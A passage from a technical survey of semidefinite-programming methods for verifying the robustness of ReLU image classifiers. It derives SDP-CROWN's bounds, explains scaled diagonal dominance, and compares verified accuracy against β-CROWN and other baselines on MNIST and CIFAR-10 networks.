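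A stronger first stage would leave fewer SDPs to solve. On 6×200, β-CROWN proved 84% of images robust in 190 seconds each, and attacks succeeded on 4%, leaving 12% undecided. Running LayerSDP only on the undecided images would bring the average to about 570 seconds per image instead of 3,180, or somewhat more if those images take longer than average. This cascade would verify at least the 92% that LayerSDP verifies alone. It could save further time by solving SDPs only for the rival classes β-CROWN had not ruled out.

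The same approach offers much less on 9×100. β-CROWN and attacks leave 17% of images undecided there, but LayerSDP verified only half as many images as β-CROWN did, so it may verify few of the undecided ones. In that case, a low average time would be of little use.

### Solvers for mixed-integer semidefinite programs

BaBSDP uses its own search, but general solvers for SDPs with integer variables already exist. For verification, such a solver could combine the matrix P with a binary variable a for each unstable neuron and branch on those variables. *Solving Sparse Mixed-Integer Quadratic Problems* (2025) states that no commercial solver supports this type of problem. The paper uses its own search to plan electricity generation, and warns that its relaxation may keep a gap even after every integer variable is fixed. A ReLU network with a box of inputs has no such gap, because fixing every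 neuron leaves an ordinary linear program.

SCIP-SDP can either solve an SDP at every node or solve linear programs and add eigenvector cuts. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 9.0* (2024) describes the SDP version as the default, and notes that which version is faster depends on the problem. In Pfetsch (2024), *Solving Mixed-Integer Semidefinite Programs*, the results for 196 problems with a limit of one hour vary widely with the application. Each cell gives the number solved and the average time:

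| Bounding method | Truss design | Least squares with few variables | Graph partitioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCIP-SDP, SDP at every node | 57, 64 s | 63, 94 s | 69, 36 s |
| SCIP-SDP, linear programs with cuts | 44, 144 s | 65, 9 s | 35, 640 s |
| Pajarito, mixed-integer linear programs with cuts | 43, 191 s | 65, 54 s | 13, 1,504 s |

SDPs solved twice as many graph partitioning problems as linear programs with cuts, but the linear programs were ten times as fast on least squares. In a newer comparison on 185 problems, the SDP version solved 167 and the linear version 109, but the linear version took a third less time on the 106 that both solved. Pfetsch leaves open how to predict which version will do better. He also puts the time to solve one SDP at only 10 to 100 times that of a linear program. The ratio is far higher when SDPs are compared with GPU bound propagation.

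No one appears to have published a test of a mixed-integer semidefinite solver on ReLU verification. Pfetsch's list of applications includes power networks, gas networks and compressed sensing, but no neural networks. The closest work may be by Sbihi, Jan and Couellan (2024), who use mixed-integer quadratic formulations to bound a ReLU network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast its output can change with its input. A test on small verification problems would be easy to set up. It would show whether SDPs reduce the number of nodes enough to make up for the extra time at each node when the solver splits ReLUs instead of the intervals that BaBSDP splits.

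### Why SDPs pay on Max-Cut

Semidefinite branch-and-bound clearly succeeds on Max-Cut, the problem of dividing a graph's vertices into two groups to maximise the total weight of the edges between the groups. Max-Cut is the two-group case of graph partitioning, the application where SDPs did best in Pfetsch's table. Two specialised solvers compute semidefinite bounds throughout the search: Biq Mac, by Franz Rendl, Giovanni Rinaldi and Angelika Wiegele, and BiqCrunch, by Nathan Krislock, Jérôme Malick and Frédéric Roupin. Biq Mac routinely solves dense 100-vertex problems, where linear relaxations are usually weak.

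The basic SDP for Max-Cut is much smaller. Each vertex gets a value of 1 or −1 according to its group, and the matrix X holds the pairwise products of these values. The only constraints are that X is positive semidefinite and that every diagonal entry equals 1, so a graph with 100 vertices has 100 equality constraints. The formula for interior-point solvers gives about 200 million operations per step, compared with 46 trillion for LayerSDP on the 6×200 network. Both Max-Cut solvers add inequalities to strengthen the bound, but they handle these through multipliers, so the core problem stays small.

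The bound is also strong from the start. The weight of a cut depends only on products of pairs of values, which the matrix represents directly. For graphs with non-negative weights, Michel Goemans and David Williamson proved in 1995 that the SDP's bound exceeds the true maximum by at most about 14%. No comparable guarantee covers deep ReLU networks, where the relaxation error can grow from layer to layer.

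Branching is also simple for Max-Cut. Each split decides whether two vertices belong to the same group, and the solver can then merge them, so both children are Max-Cut problems with one fewer vertex. The identity matrix is always a strictly feasible solution. The trace of X always equals the number of vertices, so correcting an inexact bound takes one eigenvalue calculation. In a ReLU network, a verifier can remove an inactive neuron just as easily, but not an active one.

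This simple structure allows faster methods than a general interior-point solver. Gally (2018), in *Warmstarts and other improvements in SCIP-SDP*, notes that spectral bundle and low-rank methods can work for specific applications such as Max-Cut, while most other problems need interior-point methods. Biq Mac adjusts the multipliers with a bundle method. BiqCrunch uses a quasi-Newton method that produces a valid bound at every step, so it can stop as soon as a node is settled or further effort looks pointless. *SDP-based branch-and-bound for non-convex quadratic integer optimization* (2019) extends a similar approach to a wider class of integer problems. Their constraints are also simple, and both the SDP and its dual are strictly feasible, so the solver can improve the dual bound by changing one multiplier at a time.

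Linear alternatives to SDPs are also much stronger in ReLU verification than in dense Max-Cut. Without SDPs, a dense Max-Cut solver has weak bounds unless it adds a very large number of cutting planes, while a neural network verifier can use bound propagation. The verifier also needs only the sign of the minimum, so a loose bound is enough whenever the margin is wide, whereas a Max-Cut solver has to close the gap to the best cut on every problem.

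## Deriving linear bounds from semidefinite ones, 2025

In SDP-CROWN, Chiu and colleagues avoid slow SDP solvers by working out the dual of a small SDP by hand, once for all ReLU layers. This gives a formula for a linear lower bound, which a verifier can use in the backward pass of α-CROWN. The formula is designed for ℓ2 balls. On a network with 65,000 neurons, SDP-CROWN verified 63.5% of the test images, compared with 5% for β-CROWN.

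### Why a box around a ball loosens the bound

Bound propagation handles an ℓ2 ball correctly at the network's input because it minimises the final linear function over the ball itself. The looseness comes from the lines that replace the ReLUs. The verifier chooses these lines using only each neuron's range, so they must be valid on the whole box that those ranges define.

Take n neurons whose inputs lie in a ball of radius ρ centred at zero, and the function −ReLU(x₁) − … − ReLU(xₙ). Each input ranges from −ρ to ρ, so the upper side of every triangle has slope ½. The linear function with these slopes is

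−½(x₁ + … + xₙ) − k

for some constant k. Because ReLU(x) − x/2 equals |x|/2, this is a valid lower bound exactly when k is at least half the largest possible value of |x₁| + … + |xₙ|. In the box, that sum reaches nρ at a corner. In the ball, it reaches only √n·ρ. The box therefore needs a constant √n times as large as the ball does, which is a factor of 28 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

Chiu and colleagues prove that, for a ball centred at zero, the constant can improve by at most a factor of √n, though a later passage in the paper calls this factor the least possible improvement. The whole bound usually improves by less than the constant, because the sloped part has the same minimum either way. In the ten-neuron problem, the constant improves by a factor of 3.2, but the lower bound on the negative sum rises from −6.58 to −3.16, a factor of 2.1. If only one neuron has a negative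 coefficient, the constant does not improve.

### From the SDP to a formula

Suppose the backward pass has reached a layer of ReLUs with inputs x and coefficients c. The verifier has chosen slopes g and needs a constant h such that

c·ReLU(x) ≥ g·x + h

for every x in a ball with centre m and radius ρ. The best h is the minimum of c·ReLU(x) − g·x over the ball, but the ReLUs make this problem non-convex.

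The first step splits each input into a positive and a negative part, xᵢ = uᵢ − vᵢ, where uᵢ and vᵢ are non-negative and uᵢvᵢ = 0. Then ReLU(xᵢ) is simply uᵢ. The function to minimise becomes (c − g)·u + g·v, which is linear, and the ball becomes

Σᵢ (uᵢ² + vᵢ² − 2mᵢ(uᵢ − vᵢ)) ≤ ρ² − ‖m‖²

The second step relaxes the squares. New variables Uᵢ and Vᵢ replace uᵢ² and vᵢ², and each neuron gets its own 3×3 matrix, which must be positive semidefinite:

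| | 1 | uᵢ | vᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | uᵢ | vᵢ |
| **uᵢ** | uᵢ | Uᵢ | 0 |
| **vᵢ** | vᵢ | 0 | Vᵢ |

Neither the objective nor the constraints contain products of different neurons, so leaving those products out does not loosen the relaxation. The neurons still affect each other through the ball constraint, which limits the sum of all the Uᵢ and Vᵢ. The zeros also let each 3×3 matrix split into two 2×2 matrices, one for the positive part and one for the negative part. Their top left entries must add up to 1.

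The third step takes the dual. Its main variables are a multiplier λ ≥ 0 for the ball and a multiplier μᵢ for each neuron's condition that the two entries add up to 1. There are also multipliers sᵢ ≥ 0 and tᵢ ≥ 0 for uᵢ ≥ 0 and vᵢ ≥ 0. The dual maximises

−½[λ(ρ² − ‖m‖²) + Σᵢ μᵢ]

subject to two 2×2 semidefinite conditions per neuron. Both matrices have μᵢ and λ on the diagonal. The off-diagonal entry is cᵢ − gᵢ − λmᵢ − sᵢ in one and gᵢ + λmᵢ − tᵢ in the other.

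A 2×2 matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when its diagonal entries and its determinant are non-negative. The matrix conditions therefore reduce to ordinary inequalities:

λμᵢ ≥ (cᵢ − gᵢ − λmᵢ − sᵢ)²  and  λμᵢ ≥ (gᵢ + λmᵢ − tᵢ)²

To maximise the bound, each μᵢ should be as small as possible. If cᵢ − gᵢ − λmᵢ is positive, the right choice of sᵢ cancels it, and if it is negative, the best choice is sᵢ = 0. The same holds for tᵢ. What remains for each neuron is

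φᵢ = min(cᵢ − gᵢ − λmᵢ, gᵢ + λmᵢ, 0)

and μᵢ = φᵢ²/λ. Substituting this into the dual gives the main theorem. For any λ > 0, the inequality holds on the ball with

h(g, λ) = −½[λ(ρ² − ‖m‖²) + (1/λ) Σᵢ φᵢ²]

All the neurons in a layer share one λ, so the method adds one parameter per layer. The verifier tunes each λ together with the slopes by gradient ascent, and can stop at any time because every positive λ gives a valid bound. The method also avoids the small constraint violations that can occur with numerical SDP solvers.

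The theorem also has a short proof without matrices. The term (λ/2)(‖x − m‖² − ρ²) is zero or negative on the ball, so adding it to c·ReLU(x) − g·x can only lower the function there. β-CROWN uses the same technique for split conditions. The new function separates into one quadratic per neuron, each with minimum −φᵢ²/(2λ), apart from constants. Adding these up gives h(g, λ).

### The two-neuron example

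For a ball centred at zero, the best λ is the length of the vector φ divided by ρ, and the formula simplifies to

h = −ρ‖min(c − g, g, 0)‖

where the minimum applies to each entry separately and the bars denote Euclidean length.

In the two-neuron problem on the disc, ρ = 1, both entries of c are −1 and both slopes are −½. Both entries of the minimum are −½, so h = −0.707, compared with −1 for the two triangles. The minimum value of the linear function −½x₁ − ½x₂ on the disc is also −0.707. Adding these two values and the constant 1.5 gives a bound of 0.086, which is the true minimum. The full SDP also reached this value.

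### From one layer to a network

In a network with several layers, the verifier runs the usual backward pass and replaces the constant at each layer by h(g, λ). It therefore needs a ball that contains all possible inputs to that layer's ReLUs. Chiu and colleagues get the radius by multiplying ρ by the spectral norms of the weight matrices that come before those ReLUs. This radius is large enough because the spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector, and a ReLU never increases the distance between two points.

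The ball's centre should be the neurons' inputs for the original image. The formula in the paper multiplies the weight matrices but leaves out the ReLUs, which can give an invalid ball. For example, if a single input lies between −1.5 and −0.5 and both weights are 1, the second neuron's input is always 0, but the formula gives a range of −1.5 to −0.5.

The paper also gives an example with two hidden layers. On the disc of radius 1 around (1, 1), the network's output is −|x₁ − x₂|, which has a minimum of −1.414. SDP-CROWN finds this value exactly, while the standard method gives −2. Both methods let each neuron in the second hidden layer range from −2 to 2, so the improvement comes from the ball, which limits the two neurons jointly. For simplicity, the paper computes the standard method's preactivation bounds with interval arithmetic. Linear bound propagation would show that x₁ − x₂ lies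 between −1.414 and 1.414, and with that range the standard method also gives −1.414, so this example does not need an SDP.

### Where exactness is proved

Chiu and colleagues prove that the constant is the best possible for any slopes, but only for a single layer of ReLUs on a ball centred at zero. In an image classifier, the centre depends on the image and is almost never zero. For nonzero centres, they rely on measurements from three networks and 90 verification problems, where the average constant was consistently better than α-CROWN's.

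Moving the disc in the two-neuron example to the centre (0.5, 0.5) shows what can go wrong. Both inputs now range from −0.5 to 1.5, and the triangles have slope 0.75. The lower bounds on −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) are then:

| Method | Slopes | Constant | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangles | −0.75 | −0.75 | −2.561 |
| SDP-CROWN with the triangles' slopes | −0.75 | −0.625 | −2.436 |
| SDP-CROWN with the best slopes | −0.707 | −0.707 | −2.414 |

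The true minimum is −2.414. SDP-CROWN closes most but not all of the gap, because it takes its slopes from α-CROWN, which chooses them for the box. The theorem allows any slopes, and the paper mentions optimising them directly as an extension.

With a single neuron on the same interval, the new constant is worse than the old one, at −0.4375 instead of −0.375. This agrees with the earlier observation that the triangle is at least as tight as the SDP for one neuron. Another extension in the paper prevents such losses by including the upper side of each triangle in the SDP. This requires one more parameter per neuron.

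### Results on ℓ2 balls

Chiu and colleagues tested nine networks on 200 images each, using one V100 GPU. SDP-CROWN and α-CROWN each took 300 gradient steps, and the branch-and-bound methods had a limit of 300 seconds. The table gives verified accuracy and average time per image:

| Network | Attacks | SDP-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | β-CROWN | α-CROWN | Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST MLP | 54% | 32.5%, 2.5 s | 41%, 173 s | 36%, 302 s | 1.5% | 29% |
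| MNIST ConvSmall | 84.5% | 81.5%, 12 s | 19.5%, 248 s | 16%, 257 s | 0% | 77.5% |
| MNIST ConvLarge | 84% | 79.5%, 88 s | 0%, 309 s | 0%, 307 s | 0% | 77% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A | 55.5% | 49%, 12 s | 20%, 210 s | 20%, 201 s | 7.5% | 39% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B | 59.5% | 49.5%, 16 s | 3%, 290 s | 3%, 193 s | 0% | 33% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-C | 47% | 42.5%, 10 s | 35.5%, 96 s | 35.5%, 63 s | 24.5% | 36.5% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 52.5% | 43.5%, 9 s | 18%, 225 s | 17.5%, 146 s | 6% | 33% |
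| CIFAR-10 ConvDeep | 50.5% | 46%, 25 s | 31%, 133 s | 30.5%, 133 s | 22.5% | 39.5% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge | 72.5% | 63.5%, 73 s | 6%, 286 s | 5%, 289 s | 2.5% | 47.5% |

The last column shows a simple method. It multiplies ρ by the product of the layers' spectral norms, which is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, and subtracts the result from the margin at the original image. This takes about a second even on the largest network.

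The simple Lipschitz bound beat β-CROWN on every network except the MLP, so β-CROWN is a weak baseline here. SDP-CROWN beat the Lipschitz bound by 2.5 to 16.5 percentage points. That is still a clear improvement, since estimating the Lipschitz constant more carefully with SDPs added at most two points and took up to 1.9 hours.

The Lipschitz bound does so well because of how the networks were trained. Chiu and colleagues trained each network normally, then trained a new copy to reproduce its outputs while keeping the spectral norms small. This also keeps SDP-CROWN's balls small, but it makes the classifiers less accurate. The MNIST ConvSmall network classifies 87.5% of images correctly. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists a normally trained network with the same architecture that reaches 98.5%. The product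 of its spectral norms is 1,132, compared with 1.14 for ConvSmall. On five networks not trained to keep the norms small, SDP-CROWN verified only 9% to 42% of images, although attacks failed on 53% to 98.5%. On one of the five, it verified fewer images than β-CROWN did.

Within these limits, SDP-CROWN could reduce the number of linear nodes that a semidefinite bound must replace to save time in branch-and-bound. It took between 0.7 and 3.2 times as long as α-CROWN. If the ratio is similar inside a search, one SDP-CROWN bound has to replace only two or three linear nodes, whereas a LayerSDP bound would have had to replace hundreds of thousands.

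### What the conversion loses

SDP-CROWN did best among the scalable methods on every network except the MNIST MLP. That network has only 200 hidden neurons, few enough for branching to make progress, and GCP-CROWN verified 41% of images, compared with 32.5% for SDP-CROWN. The MLP was also the only network small enough for a full SDP, which verified 53% in 0.3 hours per image.

The full SDP in this comparison is BM-Full, from Chiu and Zhang's *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (2022). Like *(DNN)^2*, it writes the matrix as YYᵀ and optimises Y with a local solver, but Y has up to about ten columns instead of two. The solver's multipliers and one eigenvalue calculation then give a valid lower bound, much like the correction for inexact SDP solutions. If the eigenvalue is too negative, its eigenvector gives a direction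 for improving the solution after a column is added to Y. BM-Full also uses preactivation bounds, with a separate linear program for each neuron's lower and upper bound. These bounds matter in deep networks; without them, the low-rank SDP was looser than the linear programming relaxation on a network with nine hidden layers.

A linear program with the same preactivation bounds as BM-Full verified only 9% of images on the MLP, so the semidefinite constraints added 44 percentage points. SDP-CROWN achieved a little over half of that improvement and ran about 400 times as fast.

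The rest was lost in the conversion to linear bounds. The full SDP keeps the products between layers, so it can rule out combinations of errors in different layers, whereas SDP-CROWN passes only a linear function from one layer to the next. SDP-CROWN also encloses each layer's values in a ball, although a weight matrix usually turns a ball into a tilted ellipsoid. One matrix in the paper turns the unit disc into an ellipse with half-axes of 1.62 and 0.62, which SDP-CROWN encloses in a disc of radius 1.62.

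The inherited slopes were probably the largest single cause on this network. When Chiu and colleagues retested it in 2026 with freely optimised slopes, verified accuracy rose from 32.5% to 44%, closing more than half the gap to the full SDP.

The 53% may be slightly too high. In 2026, attacks on the same network at the same radius failed on only 50.5% of images, and no valid proof of robustness can exist for an image on which an attack succeeds. Neither paper explains the difference. Chiu and Zhang restrict pixels to values from 0 to 1, so BM-Full may have checked a smaller set of inputs than the attacks searched. The difference is at least five images out of 200, too few to change the comparison with SDP-CROWN.

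### Why the results do not carry over to boxes

SDP-CROWN has the opposite problem when the input set is a box, because it must enclose the box in a ball. For a box of half-width ε in n dimensions, the smallest such ball has radius √n·ε. If the box is centred at zero, the new constant is −√n·ε times the Euclidean length of the negative slopes, and the standard constant is −ε times the sum of their absolute values. The sum is never more than √n times the length, so SDP-CROWN can at best match the standard bound. On CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 input values, a box that lets every value change by one brightness level (1/255) needs a ball of radius about 55/255, whereas the test on ConvLarge used a radius of 8/255.

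A full SDP does not need to enclose the box in a ball, because it can limit each input separately. Even so, it loses most of its advantage. Chiu and Zhang compared BM-Full with α,β-CROWN for both kinds of input set, on three MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The table gives the number of images verified out of 1,000 and the average time per image at the middle of three perturbation sizes:

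| Training | Input set | Attacks | BM-Full | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | ball, 0.5 | 732 | 696, 127 s | 424, 159 s |
| Normal | box, 0.03 | 775 | 729, 143 s | 713, 16 s |
| Adversarial | ball, 1.3 | 614 | 569, 38 s | 399, 94 s |
| Adversarial | box, 0.13 | 731 | 632, 102 s | 673, 11 s |
| LP-based | ball, 1.3 | 612 | 514, 129 s | 430, 33 s |
| LP-based | box, 0.13 | 791 | 768, 104 s | 743, 0.2 s |

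On the balls, BM-Full verified between 84 and 272 more images than α,β-CROWN. On the boxes, it verified 16 and 25 more on two networks and 41 fewer on the third, and it took more than eight times as long on all three. None of these networks was trained to keep its Lipschitz constant small, so the full SDP's advantage on balls does not depend on such training the way SDP-CROWN's does.

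## Semidefinite-derived bounds inside branch-and-bound, 2026

SDP-CROWN, as published in 2025, computes one bound per problem and does not branch. In 2026, Chiu and colleagues presented a successor, affine-image SDP-CROWN, which computes tighter bounds and can use them inside the branch-and-bound framework of α,β-CROWN. The earlier BaBSDP solved a full SDP at every node and probably split only once or twice per image. Affine-image SDP-CROWN instead tunes its bounds by gradient ascent on a GPU, so it can search much further in the same time.

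### Two kinds of looseness

At each layer, a verifier's linear bounds must hold on a set that contains every possible input to the ReLUs. Chiu and colleagues use "geometric loss" for the looseness that comes from making this set too large. The 2025 method incurs this loss when it encloses a tilted ellipsoid in a ball or an axis-aligned ellipsoid. The excess width is greatest in the direction where the tilted ellipsoid is narrowest. After rescaling, the enclosure is too wide there by a factor equal to the ratio of the weight matrix's largest singular value to its smallest.

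This ratio can be infinite. In CNN-small, one of the MNIST networks tested, the first layer has 3,136 neurons but only 784 inputs. The neurons' possible values therefore lie in an affine subspace of at most 784 dimensions, while the enclosing ellipsoid extends in all 3,136.

Functional loss is the looseness that remains because the verifier uses only some of the linear functions valid on its set. The 2025 method has this loss because it takes its slopes from α-CROWN, as in the earlier example of the off-centre disc. The 2026 method can use any slope for any neuron and tunes all the slopes together with its other parameters.

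A tilted ellipse from the 2025 paper makes the geometric loss easy to measure. Let x lie in the unit disc, and let two neurons have the inputs

z₁ = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ and z₂ = 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂

The minimum of −ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) is −2, at x = (1, 0). With a slope of −½ for both neurons, the linear part contributes −1 to the lower bound, and the constant depends on the set that encloses z:

| Set around (z₁, z₂) | Constant | Lower bound |
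|---|---|---|
| Box with half-widths 0.71 and 1.58 | −1.144 | −2.144 |
| Disc of radius 1.62 | −1.144 | −2.144 |
| Axis-aligned ellipse with half-axes 0.85 and 1.90 | −1.042 | −2.042 |
| The tilted ellipse itself | −1 | −2 |

### Keeping the affine image

The new method keeps the tilted ellipsoid. It starts from an ellipsoid that contains the previous layer's outputs and describes the next layer's ReLU inputs as the image of that ellipsoid under z = Wx + b, which is the affine image in the method's name. This description is exact for the first layer if the network's input set is a ball. In later layers, any error comes from the previous layer's ellipsoid.

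The bound itself follows from a short calculation. The verifier needs a constant h such that c·ReLU(z) ≥ g·z + h on the whole set. Let ẑ be the set's centre, and give each neuron j its own multiplier λⱼ > 0. The calculation adds ½λⱼ(zⱼ − ẑⱼ)² for every neuron and subtracts it again. The added terms can stay with their neurons, and each neuron's minimum then has a closed form, as in 2025. The subtracted terms add up to

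−½ Σⱼ λⱼ(zⱼ − ẑⱼ)²

so the verifier needs an upper limit σ on this sum of squares. If the previous layer's ellipsoid is rescaled to a unit ball, the sum equals uᵀMu for some u in that ball, where M = WᵀΛW and Λ is the diagonal matrix of the multipliers. (W here includes the rescaling.) The largest possible value of uᵀMu is the largest eigenvalue of M, so σ is a valid limit exactly when

σI − M is positive semidefinite

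The resulting constant is

h = −½[σ + Σⱼ (φⱼ²/λⱼ − λⱼẑⱼ²)]

with φⱼ = min(cⱼ − gⱼ − λⱼẑⱼ, gⱼ + λⱼẑⱼ, 0).

In the example, the best multipliers are 1 and ⅓. M is then diagonal with entries 1 and ⅓, so σ = 1 is enough. Both φⱼ equal −½, and the constant is −½(1 + 0.25 + 0.75) = −1.

The semidefinite condition causes the difficulty. M has a row and a column for every input to the layer, so it is 3,072 by 3,072 for the first layer on CIFAR-10, and it changes whenever the multipliers change. Chiu and colleagues say that enforcing the condition exactly would require solving a large, dense SDP at every step. The 2025 method avoided this by setting σ to the largest multiplier times the square of W's spectral norm. This choice is always valid, but it does not account for the directions in which W stretches the ball. For the multipliers 1 and ⅓, it gives σ = 2.62 instead of 1.

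### Scaled diagonal dominance

The 2026 method replaces the semidefinite condition with a stricter one that takes only sums to check. A symmetric matrix is diagonally dominant if every diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. It is scaled diagonally dominant if multiplying its rows and columns by suitable positive numbers makes it diagonally dominant. *DSOS and SDSOS Optimization* (2017), which uses such matrices to avoid SDPs in polynomial optimisation, explains that both properties guarantee positive semidefiniteness. This follows from Gershgorin's circle theorem, which uses row sums to bound a matrix's eigenvalues.

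For the matrix σI − M, scaled diagonal dominance means that there are positive numbers lᵢ with

σ ≥ Mᵢᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (lⱼ/lᵢ)|Mᵢⱼ| for every row i

The verifier sets σ to the largest right-hand side (or to zero if that is negative) and tunes the scaling factors l by gradient ascent. Every positive choice of l gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop the ascent at any time. If it instead estimated the largest eigenvalue by power iteration, a common method, stopping early could make the bound invalid, because power iteration approaches the eigenvalue from below.

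A 2×2 matrix is a simple check. If both multipliers in the example equal 1, M has 2.5 and 0.5 on the diagonal and −0.5 in the other two entries. With equal scaling factors, the two rows require σ ≥ 3 and σ ≥ 1, so σ = 3. With l = (1, 0.236), the rows give

2.5 + 0.5 × 0.236 = 2.618 and 0.5 + 0.5/0.236 = 2.618

This is the largest eigenvalue of M, because the determinant of σI − M is zero when (2.618 − 2.5)(2.618 − 0.5) = 0.25. The replacement therefore loses nothing here. *DSOS and SDSOS Optimization* notes that every 2×2 positive semidefinite matrix is scaled diagonally dominant.

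The row-sum bound can be loose for larger matrices. For example, the 3×3 matrix with 1 on the diagonal and −½ everywhere else has a largest eigenvalue of 1.5, but each row gives 1 + ½ + ½ = 2, and no scaling brings the largest of the three sums below 2. The row sums use only absolute values, so they are the same for the matrix with +½ off the diagonal, whose largest eigenvalue is 2.

This 3×3 matrix arises when two neurons share three inputs whose weight vectors have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart. The affine image of the unit ball is then a disc, for which the 2025 enclosure is exact. So that its bound is no worse in such cases, the new theorem keeps the axis-aligned ellipsoid as an extra constraint with its own multiplier η. With η = 1.5, the bound in this example is as tight as with the exact eigenvalue. The theorem also includes the upper side of each neuron's triangle, with one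 more multiplier per neuron.

The loss can be severe in fully connected layers. For 784 inputs, 784 neurons and random weights of ±1, a typical row sum of M is about 18,300, while the largest eigenvalue is about 3,100. Convolutional layers suit the method better because two pixels interact in M only if some neuron takes both as input. With a 4×4 filter, a pixel can interact only with pixels in the 7×7 block centered on it. Chiu and colleagues wrote GPU code that computes only the entries of M for these pixel pairs.

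### Branching with frozen multipliers

The search keeps α,β-CROWN's framework and changes only how it computes each node's bound. As in β-CROWN, every ReLU split adds a multiplier β, and a child node starts from its parent's multipliers, so a few gradient steps are enough.

The affine-image term takes more computation than any other part of the bound. In the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network CNN-A, each of the 4,096 neurons has up to 48 inputs and contributes up to 48² products to M, so one evaluation takes about nine million products. A search would repeat this evaluation at every gradient step of every node. Chiu and colleagues avoid this by tuning the affine-image multipliers, including the scaling factors l, only at the root. The multipliers then stay fixed throughout the search, so the whole term is a single number that the verifier computes once.

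The bounds remain valid because the theorem allows any positive multipliers, but they may be looser because the best multipliers for the root may not be the best for a child. In the tilted-ellipse example, splitting the first neuron gives a child with z₁ ≤ 0, where the true minimum is −1.41. With the root's multipliers, the bound rises from −2 to −1.58, and retuning them would raise it to −1.50. Wang and colleagues had made a similar trade-off in β-CROWN when they stopped recomputing most preactivation bounds after the root.

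Freezing can also remove the guarantee that the search ends. With linear bounds, a node has no relaxation gap once every neuron is split. If the second neuron in the example is then fixed as active, the function is linear and its minimum is still −1.41, but the frozen term keeps the bound at about −1.58. A verifier could restore the guarantee by dropping the affine-image term at fully split nodes. The paper gives no proof that the combined method is complete. The missing guarantee matters little in tests with a short time limit, because the search rarely reaches fully split nodes on networks with thousands of unstable neurons.

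### Results with a 150-second limit

Chiu and colleagues tested 14 networks on ℓ2 balls and gave every branch-and-bound method 150 seconds per instance, on a server with four RTX 4090 GPUs. Nine of the networks come from the 2025 tests and were trained to keep their spectral norms small. The other five had no such training. The table gives verified accuracy and average time for all five of these and for three of the nine:

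| Network | Attacks | SDP-CROWN (2025) | New bound | New bound with branching | β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *No norm restriction* | | | | | |
| CNN-small NOR (MNIST) | 98% | 42%, 8 s | 69%, 10 s | 86.5%, 27 s | 29.5%, 109 s |
| CNN-small ADV (MNIST) | 98.5% | 33%, 8 s | 90.5%, 4 s | 96.5%, 7 s | 2.5%, 147 s |
| CNN-small NOR (CIFAR-10) | 75.5% | 34.5%, 7 s | 51.5%, 21 s | 61.5%, 40 s | 24%, 105 s |
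| CNN-A-Adv (CIFAR-10) | 63.5% | 9%, 8 s | 39.5%, 25 s | 49%, 49 s | 12.5%, 122 s |
| CNN-A-Adv4 (CIFAR-10) | 53% | 14.5%, 7 s | 37.5%, 21 s | 42%, 43 s | 12.5%, 118 s |
| *Small spectral norms* | | | | | |
| MLP (MNIST) | 50.5% | 32.5%, 2 s | 44%, 2 s | 49.5%, 8 s | 39%, 49 s |
| ConvLarge (MNIST) | 84% | 79.5%, 33 s | 82.5%, 5 s | 82.5%, 7 s | 0%, 150 s |
| ConvLarge (CIFAR-10) | 72.5% | 63.5%, 39 s | 66.5%, 8 s | 70.5%, 14 s | 6%, 139 s |

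BICCOS, which adds cuts to β-CROWN, was never more than 1.5 percentage points ahead of β-CROWN.

Branching helped most on CNN-small NOR for MNIST, where it raised verified accuracy by 17.5 points, or 35 of 200 images. This is much stronger evidence for branching than BaBSDP had provided, because the table lists results for the root bound and the full search separately. Another 23 images remained undecided. If each used the full 150 seconds, they account for roughly two-thirds of the average time, and the images the search settled took far less time than that average.

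On ConvLarge for MNIST, branching settled no additional images and raised the average time from 5.1 to 7.4 seconds. The root bound had already verified 82.5% of images and attacks succeeded on 16%, which left only three undecided.

The tighter bound was clearly worth the extra computing time on the five networks without small norms. It took two to ten times as long to compute as an α-CROWN bound. On CNN-A-Adv, the new root bound alone verified 39.5% of images in 25 seconds each, while β-CROWN verified 12.5% with up to 150 seconds of search. The paper does not give node counts for either method, so the break-even ratio for a single node is unknown.

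### Which improvement did the work

The team did not use the affine image on the nine networks with small spectral norms, where the balls from the 2025 method were already nearly tight, so there were no affine-image multipliers to freeze. On ConvLarge for CIFAR-10, the rise from 63.5% to 66.5% therefore comes from the free slopes, and the further rise to 70.5% from branching. The root bound took only a fifth as long as the 2025 method. Free slopes alone would not explain that speedup, so the implementation probably became faster too.

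On the other five networks, the verifier used the affine image only in the first layer. A separate test compared average lower bounds over 20 images, with nine rival classes for each. On networks with large norms, freeing the slopes, then adding the affine image, then tuning the scaling factors tightened the bounds at each step. The team did not report verified accuracy for the intermediate versions, so it is unclear how much each change contributed to the results in the table.

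This also limits what the tests show about scale. The two ConvLarge networks have about 50,000 and 65,000 neurons, but the team used the affine image on five networks, the largest of which has 6,244 ReLUs. All five begin with a convolution, the kind of layer that suits scaled diagonal dominance. The method remains untested on fully connected layers, where the row sums can be much too large.

### Baselines and attack bounds

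β-CROWN and BICCOS both build their ReLU bounds on boxes, so a test on ℓ2 balls puts them at a disadvantage. The team left out GCP-CROWN because its cut generator does not produce suitable cuts for ℓ2 balls. It also did not run the 2025 version of SDP-CROWN with branching, which would have shown how much of the advantage over β-CROWN requires the newer bound.

The comparison includes no full SDP either. Figures from the new paper are not directly comparable with those that Chiu and colleagues reported in 2025, because the attack bounds differ. On the MLP, the attack bound fell from 54% to 50.5%, so the 53% reported for BM-Full in 2025 should not be compared with the 49.5% in the table above. On a second network, ConvDeep, the attack bound fell from 50.5% to 50%, and the result for the 2025 version of SDP-CROWN fell from 46% to 45.5%.

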